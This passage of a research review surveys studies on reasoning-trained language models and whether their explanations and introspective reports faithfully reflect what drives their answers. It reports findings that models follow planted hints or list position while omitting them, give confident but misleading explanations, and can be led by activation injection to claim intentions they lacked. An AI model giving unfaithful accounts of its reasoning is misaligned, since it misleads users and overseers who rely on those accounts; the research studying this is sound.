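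Later versions of STaR learned from more kinds of data. V-STaR (2024) also collected the wrong solutions and trained a second model to tell right solutions from wrong ones. Quiet-STaR (2024) had a model write short hidden rationales throughout ordinary text and rewarded it for those that made the next words easier to predict, so the training didn't need a set of questions with answers.

### What reasoning-trained models changed

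STaR has since been superseded. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, and the many models that followed it learn to reason mainly by reinforcement learning. The best-documented early case is DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In January 2025 the company described a preliminary model, R1-Zero, that received no human examples of reasoning during reinforcement learning. The model wrote many attempts at each problem, and training made the attempts with right answers more likely and those with wrong answers less likely. Its accuracy on a competition mathematics exam rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Its reasoning became much longer, and it began to revisit earlier steps and try other approaches.

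The reinforcement learning used to train R1-Zero lets a model learn from failed attempts, which STaR discarded. The model can also discover ways of reasoning that were not in any examples. But R1-Zero's reward depended only on the final answer and the format of the reply, not on whether the steps were sound.

The text that helped the model most was sometimes harder for people to follow. R1-Zero often mixed languages within one piece of reasoning. When DeepSeek trained the later R1 model, it added a reward for keeping to one language and reported that this slightly reduced performance.

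Problems that a model never solves have also become a difficulty again, because no attempt at them earns a reward. ExPO (2025), a self-explanation method, handles this much as STaR did. It gives the model the right answer, has it explain that answer, and uses the explanation as a successful attempt.

### Does the content of the explanation matter?

A model that writes out its reasoning before answering does more computation, because it does a fixed amount for each piece of text. This extra computation could improve its answers regardless of the text's content. Jacob Pfau and colleagues tested this idea in "Let's Think Dot by Dot" (2024) by training small models on a problem that involves finding three numbers in a list that add up to a target. The models could solve it after writing a row of meaningless dots, but not when they had to answer immediately, so extra computation can be enough.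 However, the models learned to use the dots only with specially designed training, and the problem had parts that a network can work on at the same time.

Another way to separate the two is to train a system on explanations and then have it answer without writing any. Andrew Lampinen and colleagues did this in "Tell Me Why!" (2022) with simulated agents that moved around a scene and had to pick the odd one out of several objects. After each choice, the agent had to predict a sentence explaining the result, such as that the choice was wrong because other objects were also red. The agent never received these sentences as clues and did not need them when tested later. Agents trained this way mastered tasks that agents trained only by reward largely failed. Predicting irrelevant sentences did not give the same benefit.

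In a further experiment, the odd object always differed from the others in colour, shape and texture at once, so the agent could not learn from reward which difference mattered. For some agents, the explanations mentioned only shape. Later, when one object was odd in colour, another in shape and a third in texture, those agents chose the one with the odd shape. The content of the explanations determined what the agents learned, so extra computation cannot account for the result.

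Results for language models are less consistent. In "Can Language Models Learn from Explanations in Context?" (2022), Lampinen and colleagues found that adding explanations to the example answers in a prompt improved the largest model they tested, and helped more than adding scrambled explanations or explanations of other examples. But Somin Wadhwa, Silvio Amir and Byron Wallace (2024) found that scrambling did little harm when they trained a small model on a larger one's explanations. They placed each explanation after the answer, so the small model could not benefit from extra computation before it answered. A few key words also worked about as well as the full text. The small model seems to have learned which ideas were relevant to an answer without learning the argument that connected them.

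Research on training models with long solutions suggests that the organisation of the reasoning can matter more than its accuracy. Dacheng Li and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-weight Qwen model on about 17,000 long solutions, which raised its score on a competition exam by 40 percentage points. Training on solutions that ended in wrong answers gave an average accuracy only 3.2 points lower than training on correct ones. Shuffling or deleting steps reduced accuracy much more. The wrong solutions still showed how to check a result and try again, and a model that already knew a good deal of mathematics may have needed to learn this more than further facts.

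In a 2025 paper, "Beyond Semantics", Kaya Stechly and colleagues trained small networks from scratch to find paths through mazes and to write out the steps of a search method before each solution. They trained some of the networks on steps from a different maze, so the steps had no connection to the problem. These networks solved about as many mazes as those trained on the right steps, and sometimes did better on unfamiliar kinds of mazes. Even the networks trained on correct steps often wrote invalid ones before a valid path.

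In "Spurious Rewards" (2025), Rulin Shao and colleagues raised a further doubt about what such training teaches. They rewarded a Qwen mathematics model at random, and its accuracy on a set of mathematics problems rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 when they rewarded correct answers. Llama and OLMo models did not show the same effect. Training had apparently made the Qwen model use an existing skill more often, so a model that improves after training on explanations has not necessarily learned anything new from them.

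The need for written steps can also fall during training, as it did for the small network that learned arithmetic from Indonesian sentences. Together with the maze results, this suggests that how much the content of the steps matters may depend on the stage of training. A network may need correct steps until it can do the task, and after that it may use the same text mainly for the extra computation it allows.

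### One mechanism or several

People and machines are most clearly alike in what explanations lead them to notice. A person who looks for a reason tends to notice a general pattern and neglect details. Lampinen's agents, which had to predict a reason, learned the feature that the reason mentioned. Both can therefore learn from fewer or more ambiguous examples, but both can go wrong if the explanation picks out the wrong feature. However, the researchers supplied the agents' explanations, so the agents were more like students repeating a teacher's explanation than students coming up with their own.

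STaR's use of hints also resembles Cascade because both start with a known result. Cascade is given the next line of an example and searches for a rule that leads to it, while a model in STaR is given the answer and generates an argument that leads to it. Both keep a guess if it reaches the known result. But Cascade checks each line, so it can identify which step it can't derive and add one rule that it can use immediately. STaR checks only whether the whole attempt succeeded, so it can't identify a particular gap. It then makes small changes to a very large number of weights, based on thousands of attempts.

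Wrong explanations also affect people and language models differently. Kuhn and Katz's students did worse after explaining mistaken ideas, whereas Li's model lost little from training on wrong solutions. This is probably because the students were learning how the world works, while the model was learning how to set out a solution in a subject it already knew. If so, explaining helps both by directing attention, but most of the evidence on language models is not about the kind of gap-filling modelled in Cascade.

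A closer comparison would give a model worked examples in a subject absent from its training, leaving out some of the necessary rules, as the physics textbook did. One version of the model would train on its own explanations of the examples, another on supplied explanations, and a third on irrelevant text of the same length. Testing each version on new problems that depend on the missing rules could then show whether explaining had led the model to discover them.

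## Whether language models' accounts predict what they do

Researchers can test a model's account of how it reached an answer by changing the question. Suppose Charton's network came with a statement that it used Euclid's method. For 160 and 120 it outputs 40, which fits the statement. For 252 and 198 the network should output 2, but a reader who believed the statement would expect 18, while a reader given a true account of the network's list of divisors would expect 2.

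Researchers can test a model's self-report by changing an input in a known way and checking whether the model's behaviour changes as the report implies. The changed version is called a counterfactual input, and a faithful account of the original answer should help an observer predict the model's answer to it. The test needs no access to a model's weights or internal activity, so it works on commercial models. Some researchers plant an influence and check whether the model mentions it, while others measure how much an explanation improves an observer's predictions, and their results seem contradictory at first.

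### Hints that models follow and do not mention

In "Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think" (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues put misleading cues into multiple-choice questions. In one set-up, the correct answer to every worked example in the prompt was (A). In another, the user suggested an answer. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the cues to wrong answers, and accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points. Turpin and colleagues reviewed 426 explanations for answers that matched the cue, and only one explanation mentioned the cue.

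Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic repeated the test on models trained to reason at length, in "Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think" (2025). They asked each question with and without a hint, and looked at the cases where the hint changed the model's answer to the hinted one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

Later studies found that how often models mention a hint depends heavily on the kind of hint. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) compared seven kinds. Models mentioned an appeal to authority in 71.8% of their answers, but a marker of confidence in only 36.4%. Sycophancy hints typically present the suggested answer as the user's own view. Models chose the suggested answer most often after these hints, in 45.5% of cases, and mentioned the hints in 43.6% of answers. The mention rates cover all answers, including those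 in which the model rejected the hint, so they are not comparable with Chen's.

*Unspoken Hints* (2025) tested how often models mentioned hints they were given for mathematics problems. The rate was often below 10% when a correct hint stated the answer, and often above 80% when the hint was an equation with several operations. A model that has to work through an equation will probably write it down, so the higher rate may have little to do with the model reporting what influenced its answer.

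Counting how many explanations mention a hint is also a crude measure. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), a study of medical questions, does this by searching each explanation for words that refer to the hint. But a model can mention a hint that made no difference to its answer, and its explanation is wrong if it gives the hint as the reason.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) therefore included equal numbers of cases where the hint had changed the model's answer and cases where the model would have given the same answer anyway. Some questions asked whether the writer of an online post had behaved badly, and the user added an opinion. When asked to explain its answers on these questions, Qwen3.5-397B never cited the user's opinion. On general-knowledge questions with planted hints, it cited the hint in 38% of the cases where the hint had changed its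 answer and 3% of those where it had not.

Claude Opus 4.8 read the same conversations about the online posts and named the user's opinion as the cause every time, so it was right only when the opinion had mattered. Counting how often it mentioned the opinion in those cases would have given it a perfect score, even though its explanations did not distinguish them from the cases where the opinion had made no difference.

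Karvonen and colleagues also found that Qwen3-8B's reasoning left out the effect of list order, an omission they had not planted. A prompt asked for a short story about two television shows from a list of 14. The model picked *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 of its responses, and its reasoning described the show as a big hit. The show was first on the list, and when the researchers moved it to the end, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 responses. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers similarly gave a sensible reason for their choice of stockings and did not mention position.

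### Measuring how much an explanation helps

Hint tests work only on models that follow hints, and newer models increasingly resist them. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, proposed a measure that avoids this problem. It works as follows:

```
1  A model answers a question and explains its answer.
2  Another model, the predictor, sees the question, the
   answer and a slightly changed question. It predicts how
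   the first model will answer the changed question.
3  The predictor tries again, this time with the explanation.
4  The first model answers the changed question.
```

Most of the questions came from six collections of records about people. For example, the model had to predict whether a patient has heart disease or whether an employee will soon leave. The changed question was another record from the same collection that differed in at most two features, such as the patient's age. Using existing records avoids the impossible cases that editing one feature at a time can produce, such as a woman in her thirties who went through menopause after 40. A seventh collection held dilemmas about self-driving cars. Mayne and colleagues took 1,000 pairs of questions from each collection, 7,000 in all, and tested 18 models with five predictors.

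They called their measure normalized simulatability gain:

```
gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without)
       ÷ (1 − accuracy without)
```

Suppose the predictors are right about 70 of 100 changed questions without explanations and 79 with them. On balance, the explanations have removed 9 of the 30 errors, so the gain is 30%. A rise from 90 to 97 would be a gain of 70%, because it removes 7 of the 10 errors. If explanations make the predictions worse, the gain is negative.

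All 18 models had overall gains, from 11.0% to 36.5%. The table gives the results for six of them. The last column is the share of cases in which all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation.

| Model | Accuracy without | Accuracy with | Gain | All five wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 63.8% | 70.1% | 17.5% | 12.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
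| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

The smallest models had the smallest gains, but Gemma 3 4B had the largest, so size seems to help only up to a point. Even with explanations, the predictors got about one in five predictions wrong on questions with only two possible answers.

Any convincing argument for the original answer might have produced part of the gain, even if it didn't reflect the model's actual reasons. Without explanations, the predictors too often predicted that the answer would change. When the model kept its answer, one predictor, gpt-oss-20b, wrongly expected a change 35% of the time without the explanation and 18% with it.

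Mayne and colleagues tested this possibility by replacing each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The borrowed explanations produced average gains of 28.0% to 33.2%, depending on the family of models. The models' own explanations produced 30.2% to 35.9%, and did better in every family, by between 1.7 and 4.3 percentage points. Most of the benefit was therefore available from a capable outsider who knew only the question and the answer. (Researchers disagree about whether the rest comes from privileged access.)

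One example shows how a model's own explanation can help predict its answers. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2 mainly cited her short time at the company, while Claude cited her low salary and entry-level job, given her age and degree. In the changed question, she had been there longer and had a postgraduate education. GPT-5.2 predicted that she would stay, and Claude still predicted that she would leave. All five predictors were right when they used the model's own explanation and wrong when they used the other model's.

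### Explanations that mislead every predictor

Across the models, all five predictors were wrong in about 5% to 15% of cases. Mayne and colleagues call the explanations in these cases highly misleading, although the predictors might have got some of the cases wrong without any explanation.

In one dilemma, a car's brakes have failed. If it continues straight ahead, it will kill four men, and if it swerves, it will kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that since the numbers were equal, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, that principle still required the car to continue, but GPT-5.2 chose to swerve, so the men died in both versions. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly. Each model answered each version only once, so a single reversal could be chance, but that is less likely when two models make the same one.

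The dilemmas had the lowest average gain of the seven collections, 6.0%, compared with 42.8% for questions about diabetes. For Gemma 3 12B the gain on the dilemmas was −30.4%, so an observer would have done much better without its explanations.

The other collections give little support for the idea that models hide their biases. In questions about income, explanations were more likely to mislead every predictor when the changed record had a different education or occupation. Changes of race, sex or age made no clear difference. The models may instead be poor at describing how they weigh the most relevant features.

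The commercial models' stated confidence gave some indication of which explanations to trust. Gains were larger when it was high than when it was medium. Oddly, across all the models, answers given with high confidence were not correct more often.

### What people gain from explanations

Mayne's predictors were all language models. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, also tested 28 people. They read a yes-or-no question and the answer from a "robot" (GPT-4), then predicted the robot's answer to a follow-up question. Hong and Roth told them to predict what the robot would say, regardless of what they thought the right answer was. The participants made predictions with and without the robot's explanation, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

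With explanations, participants' average confidence in their predictions rose from 3.21 to 4.38, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, a gain of about 5% by Mayne's formula. That increase is about 14 more correct predictions in 700, which could be chance.

Participants' written comments suggest why. They did well when an explanation stated a criterion that also applied to the follow-up question. One explanation mentioned programmes that provide free school lunches to eligible students, and a participant used this to predict the answer to a question about who is guaranteed lunch. But a persuasive detail could mislead them. After reading an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, a participant concluded that the robot would judge police officers' work dangerous, and changed a correct prediction to a wrong one.

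Hong and Roth also used language models as observers. Explanations helped these observers far more than they helped people, by about 15 percentage points for a stronger model and 30 for a weaker one. Part of this gain may have come from the observers being more willing to guess when they had an explanation, since they first had to decide whether the answer could be inferred. On the questions that people also judged, the model observer made the same prediction as the person only about 60% of the time. An explanation that helps a language model predict an answer may therefore not help a person.

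### Unexpected behaviour in ordinary conversations

Karvonen and colleagues obtained a much more negative result than Mayne's by studying open-ended requests, most of them from real users. An investigating agent, usually Claude Opus 4.6, looked through a model's responses for something unexpected. It then changed the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measured how often the behaviour recurred. One prompt contained this function:

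```
function randomNum(max, min) {
  return Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min;
}
```

Given 10 and 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma 3 27B said the range was 2 to 9, and it misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the two inputs `a` and `b`, the model misstated the range in only 1 of 30. The words "max" and "min" in the original names apparently led it to expect a range that the arithmetic does not produce.

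Karvonen and colleagues then had Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B explain unexpected behaviour of their own. Five other models, from Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8, read the explanations and predicted which changes to the prompt would alter the behaviour. Their predictions were no more accurate than when they read only the conversation. After the researchers trained the two Qwen models on the agent's findings, the models' new explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the explanations contained specific, confident claims that were often wrong.

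### Asking a model what would change its answer

A model can also propose the counterfactual input itself. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) had each model judge whether a film review was positive or negative, then edit the review as little as possible to flip its own judgment. The model then judged the edited review. The flip rate is the share of edits that changed the answer. In a second task, the models judged whether one sentence in a pair followed from the other.

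The ten models came from the LLaMA-3 and Qwen-2.5 families and ranged from about 1 billion to just over 70 billion weights. Larger models did better, with the flip rate rising about 12 percentage points for each doubling in size.

In one version of the prompt, the model had to identify the reasons for its answer before making the edit. Its edits were then smaller and more often changed words that people had marked as evidence, which made the explanations look better to people. But the edits flipped the answer less often, so the explanations were no better as a guide to what the model would do.

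A high flip rate is modest evidence of self-knowledge. Anyone can guess that replacing "wonderful" with "dull" will make a review less positive, without knowing anything about the model. Finding the smallest change that works is harder, because it requires knowing where that model switches answers. In "LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries" (2025), Harry Mayne and other researchers found that models could usually flip their answers, but changed the input much more than necessary. When told to make the smallest possible change, the models often changed too little to flip the answer.

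### How the results fit together

An explanation can leave out one influence and still be right about others. Suppose a model predicts that an employee will leave, partly because her pay is low and partly because the user has hinted at that answer. If the explanation mentions only her pay, the model fails the hint test. But an observer who reads the explanation may correctly predict that the model's answer would change if her pay were higher. Mayne's questions contained no planted hints, so failing to mention a hint could not lower the gain.

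The tasks also differ in how easy the real cause is to guess. Mayne's records list about a dozen features, most of which a sensible person might mention in an explanation. Karvonen and colleagues chose behaviour because it was unexpected, and its causes included the name of an input and a position in a list. Nisbett and Wilson's theory would account for both results. If models, like people, explain their answers by citing plausible causes, their explanations should help when the real cause is plausible and fail when it is strange. The theory would also account for the success of explanations borrowed from another model, since that model can work out the same plausible causes.

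Some explanations may help predict a model's answers because they contain useful information about the subject. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) had three older models answer questions about short passages in free text. GPT-5-mini then predicted their answers to another question about the same passage. Explanations written after the answer raised its exact-match rate by about 3 to 4 percentage points, and step-by-step reasoning raised it by 18 to 24. But Llama 3's reasoning also improved predictions of the other two models' answers by about 18 points, compared with 24 for its own. Much of the helpful information was therefore about the passage rather than about Llama 3.

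How much an explanation helps an observer depends on how well the observer could already predict the model's behavior. In Mayne's study, the three weaker predictors improved by 11 or 12 percentage points, while GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, which already predicted better, improved by about 5. So a gain measured with one observer is a poor guide to how much the same explanation would help another.

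### Limits of testing by prediction

The strongest positive evidence comes from choices between two answers, mostly about records with a few labelled features. On questions about social stereotypes, Mayne and colleagues found gains of only 9.4% for Qwen3-32B and 2.9% for Gemma 3 27B. Gains on the records also fell as more features differed between the original and changed versions. An explanation of one answer therefore mainly helps predict answers to very similar questions.

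Some prediction errors are unavoidable because a model can answer the same question differently on different runs. A predictor that always chose Qwen3-32B's most likely answer would achieve a gain of 77.8%, compared with the measured 35.6%. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 91.0% and 34.9%. Random variation therefore explains less than half of the shortfall. It also makes some reports hard to check. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 wrote that it was choosing arbitrarily, which may have been true, but testing this would require running the same question many times.

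Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, argue that existing tests based on changed inputs are unsuitable for language models. Removing a comma or asking for an explanation can change a model's answer. An unnatural edit may cause a refusal, or contain patterns that the model can exploit to pass the test. These are good reasons to distrust a test that deletes words and runs the model once. They apply less to Mayne's existing records and to Karvonen's experiments, which measured each version of a prompt over 30 responses. A further check would be to make changes that should not matter and see how often the answer changes.

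A model's account of how it works can predict its answers perfectly and still be wrong. Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of adding by carrying the 1 predicts its answer to every sum it gets right, but does not describe how it actually adds. Only evidence about the model's internal activity could show that the account is wrong.

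## Whether a model can report its own internal state

Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of carrying the 1 when adding probably came from its training text. A true report about a model's internal activity could come from the same source, so accuracy alone does not show that the model detected anything about itself. Researchers have tried to distinguish detection from repetition of training text by asking models about facts that cannot be inferred from the input, or by altering a model's activations and asking it about the change.

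### Two conditions for a test

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) sets two conditions that a test must meet before success counts as introspection in a strong sense. The first is privileged access, which here means that the report depends on the model's internal states and nobody could work it out from the input alone. The second is that the report rests on a representation about those states, such as "my answer came from a guess".

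The second condition is harder to grasp, because everything a language model outputs depends on its activations. A model that labels a film review as negative uses an internal representation of the review's tone, but the label is not a report about that representation. Singh and colleagues compare the missing step to reflection in programming, where a program, such as one written in 3-Lisp, works with descriptions of its values as well as the values themselves.

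Accurate reports cannot settle whether a model monitors its own state. Singh and colleagues imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. The rule could detect alterations reliably, and the alterations would cause its reports, but it would contain no description of the model's state. To rule out such a mechanism, researchers need tests on which it and real self-monitoring would give different answers, and ultimately evidence about the model's internal organisation.

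Some philosophers define introspection less strictly. Peter Carruthers argues that people learn about their own minds through the same inferences they use to understand others, which is close to Nisbett and Wilson's view of how people explain their judgments. A model could introspect in that sense without meeting the second condition. Singh and colleagues accept this, and they also accept that the researchers they criticise mostly define introspection more modestly.

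### Reports that an outsider could make from the text

A model's temperature is a setting that controls how randomly it chooses words. In 2025 Iulia Comsa and Murray Shanahan described a model that wrote a sentence and then correctly reported whether its temperature was high or low. Siyuan Song and colleagues then asked for either a "crazy" or a "factual" sentence. The model generally reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the setting was. Another model that read the same text did just as well, so the reports failed the first condition.

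Li Ji-An and colleagues (2025) tried to test whether a model can report its own activations. They gave the model sentences labeled 0 or 1 based on its activations when it had read each one. The model then predicted the labels of new sentences with better than chance accuracy. But the sentences described actions, and the labels partly correlated with whether those actions were morally wrong, so the model could have beaten chance by judging what the sentences meant.

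Singh and colleagues repeated the experiment after randomly shuffling the moral judgments used to find the relevant pattern in the activations. The new labels still described the activations but no longer matched the meaning of the sentences. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell almost to what it would have been if the model had always given the more common label. In another version, the labels came from the main ways the activations varied. A simple classifier given only the representations of the input words, before the network had processed them in context, predicted those labels at least as well as the model did.

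Singh and colleagues found the same problem in a 2026 study by Noam Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, in which the prompt contradicts something the model knows, for instance by presenting Rome as the capital of France. The model had to predict, on a three-level scale, how strongly its activations favoured its own knowledge. Llama 3 70B was right 46% of the time and Gemma 3 27B 48%. Classifiers that received only the two names, "France" and "Rome", were right 50% and 57% of the time. Singh and colleagues suspect that simple properties, such as how common a name is, were enough to reach this accuracy.

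Ji-An and colleagues had also reported that models could control their activations on request. A model can do this by writing a different sentence, so *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) kept the sentence fixed. The model repeated it for 50 turns and after each turn received a score based on its activations. It was told to make the score as high as possible, but not what the score measured. Across four models and three sets of sentences, some effects were statistically significant but small and inconsistent. In one set, the positive tone measured in the activations rose over the session whether the score rewarded a positive tone, rewarded a negative one or was random.

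This test is demanding, so failing it is only weak evidence that a model has no access to its activations. A model with access could still be unable to learn from 50 scores how to change those activations.

### Predicting oneself better than another model can

A fairer comparison lets an outsider study the model first. In "Looking Inward" (2024), Felix Binder and colleagues asked models about their own behaviour in hypothetical cases, such as what the second character of their answer to a given prompt would be. They fine-tuned (further trained) one model on records of its own behaviour to answer such questions about itself, and a second model on the same records to answer them about the first.

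In a study by Binder and colleagues, Llama 3 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a stronger model, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 31.8% of the time. Llama should have had no advantage if its predictions came only from the records of its behaviour that both models were trained on. When the researchers changed a model's behaviour with further training, its predictions shifted towards the new behaviour. The method did not work on more complex tasks, such as predicting features of a longer piece of writing.

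A model could succeed at these tasks by working out its answer as if someone had asked the question directly, and then reporting the second character of that answer. Minsky's machine did something like this when it used its own description to calculate what it would do. Another model cannot do this as accurately because it has different weights, so the method meets the first condition. But the model can do this without representing its own state, because it only needs to be able to start producing the answer. Binder and colleagues recognised this possibility.

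A model's advantage in predicting itself may also come from similarity between models. When Song and colleagues asked models for judgments about grammar, they found that this apparent advantage largely reflected how alike different models were. GPT-4o and Llama differ in many ways, so a close relative of Llama would have been harder for Llama to outperform than GPT-4o.

In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) tested models without fine-tuning them. The 796 problems included predicting which word a model would write at a given position in its answer and identifying which of five versions of a question had led to an answer it gave. The models had to reply without written reasoning. On average, they predicted themselves better than other models predicted them, by a margin that would appear by chance about twice in 100 attempts. However, the other models had not been trained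 on the behaviour of the model they were predicting, so they had less information about it than the outside models in Binder's study. A model that starts most answers with the same word might beat them just by having learned its own habits.

In another of these tasks, GPT-5.2 had to predict which side of an ethical dilemma it would choose after reasoning at length. Its quick predictions were closer to its eventual choices than its quick answers to the dilemmas were. Naphade and colleagues take this as evidence that the model has access to its long-term behaviour. But in Qwen3-32B, they found that asking for a prediction spread the model's attention more evenly over the text, which they suggest leads to a more careful analysis. If that is right, the request may have improved the quick answer without giving the model any access to its later answer.

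### Reporting preferences learned from choices

Dillon Plunkett and colleagues gave models new preferences that common sense could not supply. In "Self-Interpretability" (2025), they trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to choose between products on behalf of fictional characters. Each character had five random weights, one for each feature of the product. Here is an illustration with two features, each scaled from 0 to 1, for a character who dislikes noise (weight −100) and, less strongly, high prices (weight −40):

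| Washing machine | Noise | Price | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | 0.80 | −25 − 32 = −57 |
| B | 0.75 | 0.10 | −75 − 4 = −79 |

Plunkett and colleagues trained models to make choices that weigh several features, using text that never mentioned the weights. In a separate conversation, each model then had to state how heavily it weighed each feature. The correlation between the stated weights and those behind its choices was about 0.5, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. After the researchers trained the models to report some of their weights correctly, the correlation for the other weights rose to about 0.75.

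An observer could not have given these answers from the question alone, but could have calculated the weights after watching enough of the model's choices, which is how the researchers measured them. The experiment therefore shows that a model can describe something it was never told in words, but not that it knows more about itself than a well-informed outsider could. Plunkett and colleagues also acknowledge that the model may be reporting stored knowledge about its preferences rather than monitoring a decision as it makes it.

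Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, looked for the source of such reports. They trained models from the Qwen3 family on the choices of 100 characters, without any training on reports. Models of every size learned to choose well, but only the largest, with 32 billion weights, also began to report its new preferences accurately. Its reports lagged far behind its choices:

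| Training steps | Choices match the intended weights | Reports match the choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The figures are correlations. Between the two stages, the information about preferences moved to earlier layers of the network (the successive steps by which it processes an input). Atkinson and colleagues suspect that the parts that put information into words could not use it until it was available early enough. They tested this on a model with 14 billion weights and 40 layers. Its reports were poor when they trained all the layers, but much better when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20, which forced the model to store the preferences early.

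A report could still be accurate without having the same cause as the choice. The model might separately learn the fact that Gregor Samsa cares about noise, and use it only in reports. To check, Atkinson and colleagues trained 32 pairs of models on one new character each. Each pair had one accurate and one inaccurate reporter. They measured how much each newly trained part of the network contributed to choices and to reports. On a scale where 1 means the same pattern of contributions for both tasks, the accurate reporters averaged 0.34 and the inaccurate ones 0.08.

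They also switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and tested the model on the other. Accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts than the other group to restore a given share of the effect. This supports a shared cause, which the original experiment could not establish. But the two groups' scores overlap, so the method cannot yet sort individual models reliably. Nobody knows whether it works for preferences more complicated than a weighted sum.

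### Injected concepts

In "Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models" (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested whether Claude models could report something happening at that moment, as opposed to a lasting feature such as a preference learned in training. He found the activation pattern for a concept such as "bread" by comparing the model's activations for that word with its activations for other words. He told the model that a researcher could inject thoughts into its mind and would do so on some trials. He then either added the pattern to its activations or did nothing, and asked whether it detected an injected thought.

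Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models, detected and correctly named the injected concept about 20% of the time when Lindsey used the most effective layer and strength. The production models he tested gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. Opus 4.1 often reported an injection before it had written anything about the concept. Lindsey gave this as evidence that the model was not always inferring the injection from its own text, as it might after writing about bread.

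In another experiment, Lindsey put an out-of-place word into the model's answer and asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model usually answered that the word was an accident. If he had also injected the matching concept into its earlier activations, it more often answered that it had meant to write the word and gave a reason. This suggests that the model uses its earlier activations when it reports what it intended, and that anyone who can alter those activations can make it report an intention it didn't have.

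Injection meets the first condition because the text stays the same on every trial. Singh and colleagues object that a correct "yes" has two possible explanations. The model may represent that something altered its activations, or it may respond to any unusual state. Both explanations predict the same answers in Lindsey's experiment.

Singh and colleagues tested whether models can distinguish a change to their activations from a change to their prompt, using a condition they call "gaslight". They tell the model in the prompt that it is obsessed with some concept and relates everything to it, but leave its activations unchanged. When the only choices were "injection" and "no injection", Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B showed the same pattern as Claude, with few false alarms on ordinary trials and a fair number of correct detections. But the models also reported injections on the gaslight trials.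 When Singh and colleagues added "the prompt was manipulated" as a third option, Llama performed near chance and chose "injection" too often, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

These models are older and smaller than the best current ones, and the researchers could not run the test on Claude because nobody outside Anthropic can alter its activations. A pass would not have met the second condition either, because the two kinds of interference could leave different traces, and a model could learn to distinguish them as it distinguishes a positive review from a negative one. The failures do show that a low rate of false alarms in the original test is weaker evidence than it appears.

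Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald found in "Emergent Introspection in AI Is Content-Agnostic" (2026) that models could often detect that something was wrong without reliably identifying the injected concept, as a general anomaly detector would. Uzay Macar and colleagues (2026) traced detection inside a network to a mechanism that responds to anomalies. Yes-or-no detection emerged during preference optimisation, a late stage of training that teaches a model which of two answers is better. Singh and colleagues regard this work as a first step towards the internal evidence they want, but a mechanism that responds to anomalies is not yet a representation about the model's own states.

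### Information that is present but does not reach the answer

Some models cannot detect changes to their own activations. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) altered the activations of eight openly available models with up to 15 billion parameters and asked them whether anything had changed. Each trial had a matching sham trial in which nothing was altered, so always answering yes would not raise a model's score. The models' answers distinguished real trials from their shams 50.07% of the time, where chance is 50%.

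The activations contained the information needed for a correct answer. Using them, a simple classifier identified the altered trials with 95.8% accuracy in one model and 75.0% in another. A model fine-tuned for the task got all 100 altered trials and all 100 sham trials right, even though its training had not included those alterations. Qwen2.5-7B gave the same yes-or-no answer every time, but the alterations lowered its stated confidence.

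Ferrara concludes that the failure lies between the internal state and the words. This fits the results, but the failure may depend on where the alteration is made. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) gave OLMo 3 32B nine short sentences, altered its activations for one of them, and asked it which one. After early training on 8.4 billion pieces of text, a classifier identified the altered sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model was right 11.1% of the time, the chance rate. The finished base model was right 89.6% of the time, but when the researchers made an alteration of the same relative strength six layers later, its accuracy was 37.7%.

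The trained model's score is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than it appears, because a classifier could find the altered sentence 37.2% of the time before training, when the network's weights were random. The network's design carries a trace of the alteration forward to the point where the model answers. A model that learns to use this trace has learned to report one easily available fact, and may be no better at explaining how it reached a conclusion.

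### Training a model to explain its own computations

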